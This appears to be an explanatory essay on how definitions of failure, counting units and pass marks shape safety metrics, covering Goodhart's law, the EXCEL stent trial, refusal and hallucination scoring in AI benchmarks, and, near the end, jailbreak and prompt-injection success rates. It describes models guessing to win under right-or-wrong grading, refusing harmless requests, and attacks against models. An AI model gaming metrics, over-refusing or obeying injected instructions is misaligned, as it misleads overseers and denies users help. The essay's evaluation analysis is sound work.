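# How Definitions of Failure and Safety Thresholds Shape Reported Results and Developer Behaviour

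## The parts of a safety metric

A safety metric measures how often a system fails in ways that could hurt someone. Airlines count accidents per flight, hospitals count infections per patient, and AI developers count, among other things, how often a model helps with a request it should refuse. Regulators, buyers and developers use these metrics to compare systems and to decide whether one is fit to release. Many of the metrics for AI models come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of cases that pass or fail.

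A percentage like that depends on five kinds of choices that people made before the test began.

The *failure definition* is the rule that says which events or outputs count as failures. The *unit of counting* is what one divides the number of failures by, such as attempts, questions, users or miles. The choice of unit can change a figure by orders of magnitude. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of the self-harm prompts in one benchmark, a failure rate of about 2.2%. But self-harm requests made up only about 5 in every 10,000 requests in a large collection of real conversations. Yu and colleagues multiplied the failure rate by this share and got roughly one such failure per 100,000 queries of all kinds.

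The *grader* is the person, program or AI model that decides whether a case is a failure. Graders often give a score, and someone must then choose a *cut-off*, the score at which a single case counts as a failure. Graders can disagree about the same case. When Yu and colleagues had an AI model rate chatbot replies to teenagers in distress, its ratings matched an expert's exactly on 77% of 30 sampled items, and most of the disagreements were on items where the expert saw an implied meaning.

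The *pass mark* is the overall failure rate that a system must stay under for someone to accept it. The last part is the *consequence* of missing the pass mark, which might be a delayed release, a fine, an awkward headline or nothing. Published proposals sometimes omit a part. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a basis for capability thresholds that developers could cross only with sufficient safeguards. The proposal includes a measure and a consequence, but the company's chief scientist did not name a first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

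### One data set, three failure rates

An invented example shows how much the failure definition matters when everything else stays the same. An AI assistant receives 1,000 harmful requests, once each. It refuses 940, gives unusable answers to 35, perhaps because they are vague or wrong, gives partly usable answers to 15, and gives fully usable answers to 10. Failures are counted per request, the grader makes no mistakes, and the pass mark is a 2% failure rate.

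| Failure definition | Failures | Failure rate | Under the 2% pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer that is not a refusal | 35 + 15 + 10 = 60 | 6.0% | No |
| Any answer that is at least partly usable | 15 + 10 = 25 | 2.5% | No |
| Only a fully usable answer | 10 | 1.0% | Yes |

Each of these definitions is reasonable. Someone who wants to know whether the assistant recognises a harmful request will count all 60 answers, since a useless reply may only mean that the assistant tried to help and lacked the knowledge. Someone who thinks a determined person could piece together several partial answers will prefer the middle row. The last row suits someone who cares only about complete help from a single answer. But the highest rate is six times the lowest, and whether the assistant counts as fit for release depends on which row its developer picked.

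### Reclassification and behavioural response

Suppose the developer reports a failure rate of 6.0% in spring and 1.0% in autumn. It may have switched from the top row of the table to the bottom row without changing the assistant. This is *reclassification*, where the same events produce a different number. Or it may have retrained the assistant because of the metric, so that the assistant now answers differently. This is a *behavioural response*.

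A behavioural response can be a real improvement or close to worthless, because the definition of failure can steer the developer towards the cases that are easiest to change. If every answer counts as a failure, the developer can train the assistant to refuse the 35 requests that used to get useless answers. The rate drops from 6.0% to 2.5%, but people with bad intentions get exactly as much help as before. If only fully usable answers count, the developer can make the 10 fully usable answers slightly less complete. The rate drops to zero, but 25 people still get some help.

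Police statistics provide a real example of both effects. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) describes American police departments whose superiors judged them by clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved. Some officers failed to record complaints, or delayed recording them until they had solved the crime. This was reclassification, even though it took some action by the police, because the burglaries themselves were unchanged. Prosecutors and police also struck bargains in which a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Here the metric changed who received what punishment. Campbell, a social psychologist who worked on methods for evaluating public programmes, distinguished corruption of the indicator from corruption of the justice it was supposed to track.

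Reclassification and behavioural responses also call for different checks. Anyone who holds the original records can undo a reclassification by counting again under the old rule. Campbell pointed out that the police complaints were hard to check because nobody kept an independent record of them. Checking a behavioural response requires looking beyond old records to what the system or organisation does now.

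### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this at a conference in Sydney, in *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975). His law holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

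Goodhart later called his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, in an account that a central banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). The account adds a point that popular versions of the law leave out. The people being controlled change what they do to meet the target, but the authorities who set the target also like to show success and may ignore manipulation they notice. For a safety metric, this means that whoever sets the pass mark can have their own reasons to want a pass.

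Campbell reached a similar conclusion from social programmes in his 1979 paper in *Evaluation and Program Planning*, the source of the police example. He wrote that when people rely more heavily on a social statistic to make decisions, they have more reason to corrupt it, and the statistic is more likely to damage the activity it was supposed to track. Campbell's law therefore covers damage to the social processes as well as to the indicator, while Goodhart's sentence covers only the loss of a statistical relationship.

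Campbell called his own evidence "predominantly anecdotal". In one example, a Soviet nail factory would make its largest nails when planners judged output by weight and its smallest when they judged it by number of items. The definition of a nail was the same in both cases, and only the unit of counting changed. He also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. The vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to. Votes had long decided who got jobs and money, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. On this view, how far one can trust a metric depends more on the consequence attached to it than on the other four parts.

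The version that most people quote is later than both. Writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern said that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her sentence is neater than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim, since it allows no exceptions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that whether the adage is true depends on how the gap between the measure and the real goal is distributed. Where very large gaps are rare but not rare enough to ignore (a "long tail"), pushing the measure ever higher can harm the real goal. They call this strong Goodhart, and use weak Goodhart for cases where pushing further merely stops helping. Strathern's sentence is therefore best read as a warning about a tendency, which can be mild in one metric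 and severe in another.

### Four ways for a measure to come apart from its goal

Goodhart's law describes an outcome but is vague about its cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy measure M, and accepts every option for which M reaches a threshold. This threshold is a pass mark, with the sign reversed because a high score is good here.

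Noise alone is enough to cause *regressional* Goodhart. If M equals G plus random error, the options with the highest M have, on average, both a high G and an error in their favour. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. The players will be tall, but not as good at basketball as their height suggested. If G and the error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an option that scores two points above average on M will on average be only one point above average on G. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but it is the mildest of the four types because anyone who knows roughly how noisy the measure is can mark the score down accordingly.

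In *extremal* Goodhart, the measure works well over the ordinary range and fails outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for, so a rule that predicts storm damage from its readings will fail in the storms that matter most. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and stresses that the change can be sharp and come with little warning. The invented assistant could have a similar problem. Among ordinary assistants, a high refusal rate on harmful requests may well go with good judgement, but an assistant that refuses everything, even requests for a soup recipe, would have the highest possible rate.

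*Causal* Goodhart arises when the regulator's own action breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. For example, a planner uses wind records to find a gusty valley and fills it with windmills, which slow the wind. The records were accurate and the planner understood them correctly, so better data would not have helped unless the planner also allowed for the windmills' effect. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where someone sets the measure directly, as when a teacher alters marks and the pupils learn nothing extra. These cases are the closest in their scheme to reclassification.

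*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. French colonial officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat. As *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells it, rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so that they would breed and supply more tails. Campbell's law falls mostly in this category, as does most of the evidence on how hospitals and schools respond to targets.

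*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection seems historically right, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that their categories do not match what Goodhart first discussed. But the regressional kind still matters, because it means that a reported failure rate can make a system look safer than it is even when nobody has changed a definition or tried to game anything.

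### Why some definition is unavoidable

A safety test needs a definition of failure because safety is not a single quantity that a test can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, treats safety as an abstract phenomenon that can be measured only through a proxy, so one has to ask whether the proxy represents what matters. If the tester writes no rule, the grader still has to classify the 35 useless answers and the 15 partly usable ones, and will do so by a rule that nobody else can see.

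Publishing all four counts, 940, 35, 15 and 10, is an improvement because readers can then apply their own definition. But someone still has to decide where "nothing usable" ends and "partly usable" begins, and a pass mark still needs one number. Weighting the answers by severity also requires a choice. If a fully usable answer counts as one failure and a partly usable one as half a failure, the rate is (10 + 7.5) / 1,000, or 1.75%, and the assistant passes. It fails once the weight on a partly usable answer reaches two-thirds, and it is hard to see what fact about the transcripts could settle whether the right weight is 0.6 or 0.7. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

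Dropping the numbers and relying on judgement would not help either, because a panel that reads transcripts and votes on whether an assistant is safe also applies some idea of failure. Campbell wanted evaluators to collect the views of staff, clients and observers, and to treat a statistic as suspect when it disagreed with them, but he thought both kinds of evidence fallible. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, accepts that any metric brings some distortion and sees the practical task as specifying metrics closer to the true goal.

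Some definitions are more careful than others. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing AI-controlled machines in simulation, records whether the machine completed its task separately from whether it did anything unsafe. It doesn't count a robot as dangerous just for running out of time, or as successful if it finished the task by unsafe means. The definition covers only what the simulator can observe, so it leaves out long-term effects and harms that depend on a moral judgement.

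A definition can also be exact and still be bad. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes how safety scores can improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain. Campbell described a similar problem in Texarkana, where private contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to test gains. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. When this was discovered, they replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test.

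## Deciding what counts as a failure

Defining failure means deciding which events count, how severe they must be, and how to treat partial failures. This is harder for AI models because they can decline to answer, which may be the right response or may leave someone without help.

A definition of failure can exclude a whole class of events. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), in which the developer xAI publishes its test results, does not count obvious role-play as lying in its honesty test. A definition can also set how severe an event must be to count. In ABSORB II, a trial of a dissolving stent, the rate of heart attacks around the time of the procedure depended on the definition used. Under one that required only that troponin, a protein from damaged heart muscle, reach five times its normal limit, 29.7% of patients with the dissolving stent had a heart attack. The trial's own definition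 gave 3.9%. A third definition, which required a tenfold rise in a different marker, gave 0.6% across the whole trial.

### Stents or bypass surgery: the EXCEL trial

The definition changed the size of the number in ABSORB II, but in EXCEL, a larger trial, it changed which treatment looked safer. EXCEL compared stents with surgery for a narrowed left main coronary artery, which supplies blood to much of the heart. A stent is a small mesh tube threaded into the artery to hold it open, while surgery grafts another vessel around the narrowing. The trial ran at 126 centres in 17 countries and excluded people who were having a heart attack or whose disease was very complex, according to *NOBLE and EXCEL*. It randomly assigned 1,905 patients to stents or surgery. The main outcome was a composite of death, heart attack or stroke.

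Both treatments injure some heart muscle even when they go well, so the trial had to define how much injury counts as a heart attack. EXCEL's protocol used CK-MB, an enzyme that injured heart muscle releases into the blood. According to Healio's *Procedural MI rates during revascularization vary widely based on definition* (2020), a patient was counted as having a heart attack if CK-MB rose above ten times the upper normal limit, or above five times with supporting evidence from an electrocardiogram, an angiogram or a scan. The same cut-offs applied to both treatments. The Third Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction, an international standard, has lower cut-offs but requires supporting evidence, and its criteria after stenting differ from those after surgery.

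John Gregson, Gregg Stone and other EXCEL investigators later counted the same patients under both definitions. Cardiovascular News covered their analysis in *EXCEL analysis supports protocol definition of procedural myocardial infarction*.

| Definition of a heart attack around the procedure | Stents (935 patients) | Surgery (923 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| EXCEL protocol | 34 (3.6%) | 56 (6.1%) |
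| Third Universal Definition | 37 (4.0%) | 20 (2.2%) |

Surgery looks worse than stents in the first row but better in the second, and both differences are statistically significant. The stent figure is nearly the same in both rows, so the reversal comes from the surgery figure. At least 36 of the 56 surgery patients who had a heart attack under the protocol's definition did not have one under the universal definition.

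The choice of blood marker also matters. The investigators had troponin results for only about half the patients, so they used CK-MB for the others. When they applied the universal definition with troponin alone, they found no significant difference between the treatments.

The choice of definition also affected the trial's headline result, the composite of death, heart attack and stroke. It was similar in the two groups at three and five years under the protocol definition, but more common after stenting under the universal definition.

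The European Association for Cardio-Thoracic Surgery had estimated that the universal definition would show 80% more procedural heart attacks with stents than with surgery, according to *Revascularization strategies in Non-ST segment elevation myocardial infarction*. The later count was very close to this, at 4.0% with stents and 2.2% with surgery, a ratio of about 1.8. The original protocol listed the universal figures as a secondary outcome but made troponin samples optional, and the first publication left the figures out because there were too few samples.

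Critics also disliked a rule that allowed a heart attack to be diagnosed from a blood test alone. *Invasive Treatment of Left Main Coronary Artery Disease* calls this a new definition, unique to the trial. *Mechanisms and Definitions of Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction* traces it to the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions, a professional body for cardiologists who place stents. It adds that the trial collected data for both definitions and adopted the society's once it was published. Each profession favoured the definition that made its own procedure look better, but that does not tell us which definition is better.

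The investigators replied that a trial's main conclusion must rest on the outcome named in advance in its protocol. They also proposed that a good definition should identify events that predict something that matters to patients, and predict it about equally well after either treatment. The protocol definition met both tests. A heart attack under that definition was associated with about twice the rate of death from cardiovascular disease over five years, and the increase was similar after either treatment. Under the universal definition, a heart attack after surgery was associated with about twelve times the usual rate of cardiovascular death, while one after stenting was associated with hardly any increase.

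This is a strong reply, because if the universal definition picks out grave events after surgery and mild ones after stenting, a comparison of 20 with 37 is unfair to stents. But there were few events. The estimate for stents is compatible with anything from about a third of the usual death rate to nearly four times it, so the universal definition may be less lopsided than it looks. Donald Cutlip, a Harvard cardiologist, drew a different lesson in an editorial that Healio quotes, suggesting that no single definition may fit both procedures. If surgery releases more of the enzyme than stenting does for the same amount of lasting harm, using the same cut-off for both may be unfair.

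Counting deaths avoids most of this argument. *Beyond CABG vs. PCI* reports that, at five years, deaths from any cause were 3.1 percentage points more common after stenting than after surgery (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1). A patient who mainly wants to survive should probably look at that figure before either count of heart attacks. However, the interval only just excludes zero, and NOBLE, another trial comparing stents with surgery, found similar mortality in its two groups.

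NOBLE left procedural heart attacks out of its main outcome altogether. That outcome occurred in 28% of stent patients and 19% of surgery patients, though it also included repeat procedures. Leaving out procedural heart attacks removes the need to agree on a cut-off, but severe heart damage during the procedure then counts as a failure only if the patient dies or has another event included in the outcome.

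### Partial failures

EXCEL's composite counts a death and a rise in an enzyme as one failure each. A similar problem arises in AI benchmarks when a task has many parts. One common solution is all-or-nothing scoring, where a task succeeds only if the work meets every criterion. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 scored 57.5% under this rule on APEX-Agents, a set of simulated tasks from banking, consulting and law. On a legal benchmark with the same kind of rule, Grok 4.6 scored 15.8%, the highest of five models.

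A model can do a lot of competent work and still get a low score like this. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one with 95% probability, independently of the others. The probability that it meets all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each criterion earned partial credit, the same work would score 95% on average. A client who needs a contract without a single serious mistake will care about the 36%, while a lawyer who plans to check and correct the draft may care more about the 95%.

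The same all-or-nothing rule that makes a capability test strict makes a safety test lenient. If a harmful project has 20 steps and the failure definition requires a model to help with all of them, a model that helps with 19 passes. A designer who copies the rule from a capability benchmark into a safety benchmark may not notice that it has become lenient.

Some tests combine all-or-nothing scoring with partial credit. In an internal test of changes to the software that runs its models, xAI gives credit for parts of a change but removes that credit if the change fails a hidden test of how it works with the rest of the system. A safety benchmark could give partial credit for a careful answer but none if the answer includes a single dangerous instruction. The designer would still have to define which instructions are dangerous enough to remove all credit.

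### Refusals as failures

An assistant that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a benchmark that contains only harmful ones, so the designer also needs to include harmless requests and count refusals of them as failures.

Combining harmful and harmless requests into one error rate is not enough, because the result depends on the mix. In an invented test with 950 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, a model that refuses everything makes 50 mistakes, an error rate of 5%. A more useful model that helps with 6% of the harmful requests and refuses 2% of the harmless ones makes 57 + 1 = 58 mistakes, or 5.8%, so it scores worse. With 500 requests of each kind, the model that refuses everything would have an error rate of 50%, and the more useful model 4%. If the tester reports the two rates separately, the mix no longer matters, and readers can decide how many needless refusals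 they would accept to prevent one harmful answer.

xAI reports two separate rates for HackerBench, its internal set of cybersecurity tasks. Grok 4.6 helped with 6.9% of the harmful or "dual-use" requests, meaning requests that could serve attackers or defenders, and refused 0.0% of the harmless ones. The highest rate of help with harmful or dual-use requests was 35.7%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results have two limitations. Four of the five models refused none of the harmless tasks, and the fifth refused 1.1%, so those tasks were probably easy to recognise as harmless. A model could refuse none of them and still turn away a security engineer whose request sounds alarming. The test also treats helping with a dual-use request as a failure. A developer who wants its model to help defenders could reasonably count some of that help as a success, which would make GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.7% look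 less bad.

A refusal can be the wrong response even to a request the model should not fulfil. The 2.2% failure rate for Claude 3 Haiku on self-harm prompts, which Yu and colleagues used, counts every refusal as a success. In xAI's self-harm test, a model also fails if it refuses without directing the person to help, or if it misses the meaning of a message that implies a crisis. By this standard, the failure rate was 0.50% for Grok 4.5 and 0.84% for Grok 4.6. This definition is better for a person in distress. But xAI labels the result "compliance", which suggests that the model helped with self-harm, when some of the failures may be refusals that didn't direct the person to help. These two kinds of failure need nearly opposite corrections, so a separate figure for each would be useful.

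### Tasks left out of the score

A tester can leave refused tasks out of the score instead of counting them as successes or failures. xAI did this in an internal engineering test of 29 tasks, such as debugging the systems it uses to train models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused two tasks and scored 52.1% on the other 27. If xAI had counted the refusals as zeros and weighted every task equally, the score would have been about 48.5% (52.1% × 27/29). GPT-5.5 refused one task, and the same change would lower its score from 46.4% to about 44.8%.

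In this case, the scoring rule changes the gaps between the models but not their order. GPT-5.6 Sol is behind Claude Opus 5, which scored 52.6%, by half a point under xAI's rule and by about four points if refusals count as zeros.

Dropping a task means assuming that the model would have done as well on it as on the rest, and nobody knows whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have. Its score over all 29 tasks is 48.5% if the two refused tasks count as zero, and would have been about 55.4%, ahead of Opus 5, if it had earned full marks on both. The 52.1% that comes from dropping them is a guess between these extremes, and a reasonable one for a reader who wants to know how capable the model is. The 48.5% is more relevant to an engineer who wants the work done, because a refused task is still undone.

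Here the exclusion helped a competitor of xAI, and xAI disclosed it in a footnote. But a general rule of excluding refused tasks would be easy to exploit. A model that refused its ten hardest tasks and completed 15 of the other 19 would score 79% despite completing only 52% of the test.

Testers who care only about ability can try to prevent refusals. xAI turned off Grok's production safeguards when it tested hacking ability. Where possible, it also used other developers' figures from tests without safeguards. Refusals then had much less effect on the score, and xAI measured them separately in HackerBench. This approach requires access to a version of the model without safeguards, which outside testers often lack.

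### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model can also decline because it does not know the answer, and most benchmarks count this abstention as a failure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models still hallucinate, producing plausible but false statements. They asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

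Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score is p for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero, even if the model is almost certainly wrong.

Two hypothetical models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 of them right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. A leaderboard based on these scores would rank the second model higher, even though it gave users 30 wrong answers and the first gave none.

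Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives some credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests will not help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

Their remedy is to pick a confidence level t, tell the model what it is, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. The expected score from answering is then

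p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated level.

For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. At 75% answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Under this rule the cautious model in the example still scores 60, while the guesser scores 70 − 90 = −20. Setting t to zero removes the penalty and restores ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

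Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to state the level in the instructions of mainstream benchmarks. Without a stated level, a cautious model and a bold one may both be behaving sensibly for different purposes, and their ranking depends on a penalty that the instructions don't mention. If the level is stated, one model could in principle be best at every t, because it can adjust how readily it answers.

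The rule depends on the model having a fair idea of how likely it is to be right. A model that is 90% sure but right only 60% of the time will answer at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. The penalty reveals this overconfidence but does not correct it by itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that training can help. Training with right-or-wrong rewards often made models' confidence less accurate and increased their wrong answers on other kinds of problem. The researchers then had models state a confidence and added a Brier score to the reward, which penalises the squared gap between that confidence and the result. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.09 at 30%. Both the answers and the stated confidence became more accurate.

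Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in their rule, which sorts answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" and gives all wrong answers the same penalty. At t = 0.75, a wrong birthday and a wrong dose of medicine each lose 3 points. They would ideally match the penalty to the real harm, but think this impractical because harm varies with the question, the application and the user. They consider an arbitrary level that everyone can see good enough for a benchmark, though it is less clearly good enough for deciding whether to use a model in a hospital.

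### What a hallucination rate measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives abstention some value. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions, which models answer without search tools. The instructions tell each model that abstaining is better than being wrong and that it should answer only if it is confident. An AI grader sorts the answers into four groups. For a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

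The firm's *hallucination rate* is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. The models in this table are invented, and each faces 100 questions. The net score, which Artificial Analysis also reports, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones.

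| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Wrong as share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 9 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% | 9% | 81 |
| B | 60 | 24 | 16 | 24/40 = 60% | 24% | 36 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0/100 = 0% | 0% | 0 |

Model A has a far higher hallucination rate than model B but gives its users far fewer wrong answers. Model C answers no questions and has the lowest hallucination rate of the three.

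The hallucination rate shows what a model does when it lacks the right answer. This matters to a developer who wants to send a question to a search tool or a human expert whenever the model answers "I don't know". Model A would almost never give that answer, so the developer would have little chance to catch its errors. The share of all questions that the model gets wrong is more useful to someone who will simply read the answers and whose questions resemble those in the test. Neither figure is much use without accuracy, as model C shows.

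The rate can also go up when a model improves. Suppose model B learns the answers to the 16 questions it used to abstain on. It now gets 76 right and still gets 24 wrong, but its hallucination rate rises from 60% to 100% because the denominator now contains only wrong answers.

Actual results vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the lowest rates on the current version of the test as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Those two rates are not directly comparable with the first three, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

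Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is a real counterpart to model A. It answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers must have been wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%, because 22 is about 69% of the 32 questions in every hundred that it did not answer correctly. In the 2025 paper by Jackson and colleagues, the much weaker Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of only 26%, but 26% of the remaining 84 questions is also about 22. The question sets differ, so the two results are not a fair comparison of the models, but they show that hallucination rates of 26% and 69% can go with about the same share of wrong answers.

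Model C also closely resembles a real model. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in September 2026, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The net score gives such models some protection too. Jackson and colleagues point out that when the benchmark began, a model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. They add that this is rare in practice, since even the most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index of model ability and the avoidance of hallucination 5%. A model that always abstained would get full marks for avoiding hallucination but none for accuracy.

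A developer can also improve a model's net score while worsening its hallucination rate. The net score subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5 in the formula of Kalai and colleagues, so answering when 60% sure raises the expected score. If model B answered ten questions on which it used to abstain, and was 60% sure of each answer, it would typically get six right and four wrong. Its net score would rise from 36 to 38, and its hallucination rate from 60% to 28/34, or 82%. Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, it scored 7 points higher on the benchmark than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when unsure.

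Those figures imply a hallucination rate of 36% for Opus 4.8. xAI's model card gives the same model a "hallucination rate" of 3.4%. xAI used its own questions and measured the share of responses that contained an unsupported or invented claim, so every response without one lowered the rate, including correct answers to easy questions. Artificial Analysis excludes correct answers when it calculates its rate. A buyer who compared the 36% from Artificial Analysis with a competitor's 1% or 2% from xAI would see a large difference in honesty that might come entirely from the different definitions.

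## Choosing the unit of counting: attempts, questions and miles

The two hallucination rates for Opus 4.8 differ partly because the two firms used different denominators. Changing the unit of counting can alter a figure just as much, even when everyone agrees on which answers are failures.

Suppose 200 people send a chatbot 10,000 messages in a month. Forty of the people make a total of 500 harmful requests. The chatbot gives 20 harmful answers, which go to 12 people.

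| Unit of counting | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 20 / 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests | 20 / 500 | 4% |
| All users | 12 / 200 | 6% |
| Users who made a harmful request | 12 / 40 | 30% |

The first rate helps predict how many harmful answers next month's traffic will produce. The second describes how well the chatbot resists a harmful request, and the last is closest to the chance that a person seeking harmful help will get some. The first rate also falls when people send more harmless messages. Another 10,000 would halve it to 0.1%, although the chatbot would be no safer.

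### Repeated attempts

The last row is high partly because people can ask again after a refusal. The invented data set of 1,000 requests includes only one attempt at each, so it could not show the effect of asking again.

If a single attempt fails with probability p (a failure here being a harmful answer), it passes safely with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them pass safely with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

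1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, this is 9.6% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100.

The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of failing on each attempt, but this is rarely true of real requests. Some may get a harmful answer every time and others never. In each row of the next table, 1% of single attempts fail on average. The other columns give the share of requests that fail at least once.

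| How the failures are spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One request in 10 fails 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One request in 100 always fails, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester who knows only the single-attempt rate can't tell which row applies. The formula gives the highest possible figure for a given average, because an even spread leaves no request completely safe. That ceiling holds only if later attempts are no more likely to succeed than the first, so a person who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the top row shows.

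Publishing the rate at several numbers of attempts solves most of this problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the model's test results, gives success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts for attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. Such rates also help the developer decide what to fix. A rate that hardly rises with more attempts suggests that a few requests cause most of the failures, while a steep rise suggests a weakness spread across many requests.

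### When two attack success rates can be compared

Testers often report the results of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading. The rate is usually the share of *goals* an attacker achieved, such as getting an answer to a particular harmful request, and researchers allow different numbers of attempts per goal.

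The paper treats a published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test represents, and what the attacker can do. Comparing two rates is then meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each published rate is a sound estimate of its own probability.

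Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a failure of coherence is a published comparison of two jailbreaks, methods for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The researchers who ran the comparison reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older Meta model. But they took one response per request for the rival, while for their own method they took 392 and had a scoring program pick the most promising. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The 89% may be a fair measure of what 392 tries can achieve, but it does not show that the method is better than one that had a single try. The rival method had already generated 500 candidate attempts per request, so a fairer test would have counted its best result over 392 of those.

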